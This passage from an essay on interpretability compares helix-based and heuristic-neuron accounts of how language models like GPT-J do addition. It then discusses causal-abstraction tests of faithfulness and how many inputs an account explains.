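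The two accounts might describe successive links in one causal chain. A neuron that responds to even numbers could read the circle with two steps, and a neuron that responds to a range of results could read the line and the circle with 100 steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J construct the helix for the sum and that layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. They also describe individual neurons in terms of helices. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism. An account with variables for both the helices and the heuristics would have a wider range than either alone, but this evidence does not show that the two fit together in this way.

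The two accounts do disagree about whether the model calculates the sum by a single method. Researchers could test this by replacing the helix for a + b in layer 18 of GPT-J with the helix for another sum, while leaving the model's information about a and b untouched. If later layers simply read the sum, the model should switch to the new answer. If many heuristics respond to a or b separately, they should continue to favour the old one.

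Another test is whether the accounts explain the models' mistakes. GPT-J gets 80.5 percent of sums below 100 + 100 right, and a procedure that added angles perfectly would get all of them right. Both teams ran their main experiments only on problems that the model had solved, so those experiments cannot show whether either account explains the mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues did examine mistakes separately. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of applicable heuristics does not explain its mistakes. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This finding begins to explain the mistakes, while the pure rotation account implies nothing about them until somebody specifies how the rotation goes wrong.

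### Inputs covered against faithfulness

A network may also use one method for some inputs and a different one for others. An account of one method will then be right about only part of the behaviour, and we need to know how large that part is.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) measured this for networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences. The researchers tested pairs drawn from 1,000 examples that a network had answered correctly. For each pair, they patched an activation from one example into the other, once in each direction, and checked whether the output changed as the proposed algorithm implied. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which *every* pair passed. If examples 1, 2 and 3 all pass with one another, but example 4 passes only with example 1, the largest set has three members.

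This test rejects scattered successes, as does the neighbourhood condition that excluded the Goodmanized law. But it accepts any set of examples that happen to pass together, even if they are not similar to one another.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trade-off for accounts that are only partly right. An account's *strength* is how many inputs it explains at a given level of faithfulness, and requiring more faithfulness usually reduces that number. As a remedy, the paper combines several algorithms into one account that uses different variables for different inputs. For some inputs, the combined account has no inner variables and doesn't explain how the network reaches its output. In experiments with GPT-2 small on arithmetic and Boolean logic (reasoning with "and", "or" and "not"), combined accounts explained more inputs than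 single algorithms did at every level of faithfulness.

If an account has no inner variables, the inputs it covers do not count towards its strength. This agrees with Hitchcock and Woodward's threshold, since the account could not pass any testing intervention on an activation. It cannot be wrong about what happens inside the network, but only because it contains no claims about it.

Combining algorithms can still deepen an explanation, unlike combining unrelated laws. Suppose a network handles small numbers by one method and large numbers by another. If it has just added two small numbers, the combined account lets us work out what it would have done with large ones. This what-if question concerns the same network and the same output, and an account of the first method alone gives the wrong answer or none. The combined account is deeper only if it correctly states when the network switches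 methods.

The faithfulness level plays much the same role as the tolerance, so we should compare accounts at the same level, or show that one does better at every level. Even then, an account that explains more inputs may not have a range that contains its rival's. Suppose that, at the same level, one account explains 600 of 1,000 inputs and another explains 500. If the first account's 600 include all of the second's 500, the first has the wider range. If 100 of the second account's inputs fall outside the first's 600, each account can be used to answer what-if questions that the other can't. The first account still ranks higher by count, but only because counting treats every input as equally important.
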